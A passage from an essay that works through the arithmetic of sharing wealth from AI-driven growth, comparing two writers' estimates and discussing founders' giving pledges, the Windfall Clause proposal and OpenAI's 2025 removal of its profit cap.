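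The multiplication is correct, but a share of wealth is different from a share of income. The Center for Global Development puts the world's wealth at about $500 trillion, or $63,000 per person, and average income at $13,170 a year. If wealth grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would again come to about $63,000 per person. But most people live on wages, and $63,000 invested at 5 percent brings in only about $3,100 a year. If income also grew a hundredfold, paying out 1 percent of it would give each person $13,170 a year. That would be a large raise for most Filipinos and a steep cut for most Americans.

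Only about 6 percent of Americans' charity goes to international causes. If the American economy grew from $30 trillion to $3,000 trillion a year and Americans gave the same share of it, divided the same way, about $3.6 trillion a year would go abroad, or about $470 for each person outside the United States. If the economy instead grew a millionfold from its current size, the amount would be about $4.7 million per person.

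Laine's calculation assumes a much smaller group of donors, American billionaires, who spend 1 percent of their wealth on people abroad. He calculates that their wealth would have to double 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1 percent could pay for $500,000 for every person on Earth. His arithmetic is also right. Giving 8 billion people that much would cost $4,000 trillion, so the billionaires would need $400,000 trillion. Sixteen doublings multiply a fortune by 65,536, which implies a starting point of about $6 trillion, close to what American billionaires owned when he wrote.

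The two calculations seem far apart mainly because Alexander counts everyone's wealth, while Laine counts only that of a few hundred families, who own little more than 1 percent of it. At Alexander's hundredfold growth, Laine's donors would give each person a single payment of about $760. After eight of the sixteen doublings in Laine's target, they could give about $2,000. All sixteen would take four years with a doubling every three months, but more than a century with one every seven years. Alexander concedes that people in the first industries to be automated may have "a very bad time" before the growth arrives.

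Both calculations also depend on prices. Laine measures wealth by its power to buy what people need, so growth that only raised rents would not count towards his doublings. Rising prices are a bigger problem for Alexander's version. If the economy grew a hundredfold and land prices rose with it, someone with the same income as before could buy only a hundredth as much land. Machines might make food and medicine almost free while a small flat near one's family became unaffordable.

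Alexander's advice to savers has a similar weakness. He says $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million, but that would happen only if the shares kept pace with the whole economy and their owner sold none of them. Someone who lost a job early on might have to sell them all within a year.

The owners may not see a small share as small either. Comfort takes limited resources, but some wants grow with the means to satisfy them. If more energy and computing power could extend an owner's life, giving away 1 percent might mean giving up 1 percent of their future years. Someone who wanted to fill galaxies with monuments, or with happy beings, would also miss that 1 percent. The generosity argument is strongest for owners who mostly want comfort.

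### What the founders have promised

Some of the people getting rich from AI have promised to give away far more than 1 percent. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that the company would match its staff's donations of shares. In May 2025 he suggested a tax of around 3 percent on AI companies' revenue. If the world economy grew a hundredfold and those companies supplied most of it, such a tax would raise more than the world produces today.

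For now the sums are much smaller. According to Fortune's *wealth inequality* coverage, Anthropic's staff gained $430 billion overnight when the company went public in November 2026. If they gave it all away, each person alive would get about $54. That much money could pay for a great deal of medical research but could not replace wages.

Other rich people in technology disagree about whether they should be taxed. Bill Gates said in November 2026 that a billionaires' tax was the only option in the age of AI, with philanthropy drawing on "whatever's left over". When a union proposed a one-time 5 percent wealth tax on California's billionaires in late 2025, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moved many of their holding companies out of the state. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he was fine with the tax. Elon Musk, whose fortune passed $600 billion that December, expects money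 to "disappear" as AI makes work irrelevant, according to Fortune. If he is right, a pledge of money would be worth little, and people would depend on whoever decided what the machines made.

Pledges are also easy to postpone. The Giving Pledge, which Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, asks billionaires to promise to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or in their wills, and nobody can enforce it. Many of the first signatories are now much richer than when they signed, because their fortunes grew faster than they gave them away. In an economy that doubled every few months, a donor could always argue for waiting, since next year's gift would be much larger.

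### Binding a company in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment to share enormous profits before any of them is close to earning them. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It would owe 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of gross world product, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of profits above 10 percent.

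They give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company would owe about $24 billion on the second band and $464 billion on the third, for a total of $488 billion, or about $49 for each of 10 billion people. If one company's profits reached half of world output, as they might under full automation, the same formula would yield more than $5,800 per person. The clause would therefore pay little unless something close to the ruling-class scenario, which is roughly the situation it is meant for, had already happened.

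Signing early costs little because the profits are so unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company with a 1 percent chance of earning them, the expected cost today is about $650 million, not much more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The low expected cost should also make the clause legal, since American courts judge a company's decisions by what its directors knew at the time. For example, the stock options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 later brought him over $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay when granted. Unlike most taxes, the clause could also send money to people in other countries, such as the worker in Manila, as well as to Americans.

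But the same gap between the cost of signing and the cost of paying would give a company a reason to break its word. Directors who had accepted an expected cost of $650 million would owe $488 billion a year, perhaps to people who could no longer put pressure on them by striking, revolting or voting. Frightened elites faced the same commitment problem before they extended the vote. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that companies might use loopholes or refuse to pay, and that the clause probably can't solve this alone. A company could also shift its profits to a subsidiary that had never signed.

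OpenAI has already replaced one promise of this kind. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. If a $1 billion stake had grown to $1 trillion, the investor would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $900 billion. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. In exchange, the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares, with a right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. These shares may well be worth more to the nonprofit than the cap if OpenAI does moderately well, but the cap would have given it more of the most extreme profits. State officials in California and Delaware had to approve the change and negotiated conditions, but a company whose machines no government could overrule would not have needed their approval.

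Shares a founder has already given to a foundation are safer than a promise to give them later, because the founder can't simply keep them. But the foundation will receive dividends only if somebody can make the company pay them. Founders who want to be held to their promises would therefore do best to hand over the shares, along with some voting rights, while courts and governments can still enforce the transfer.
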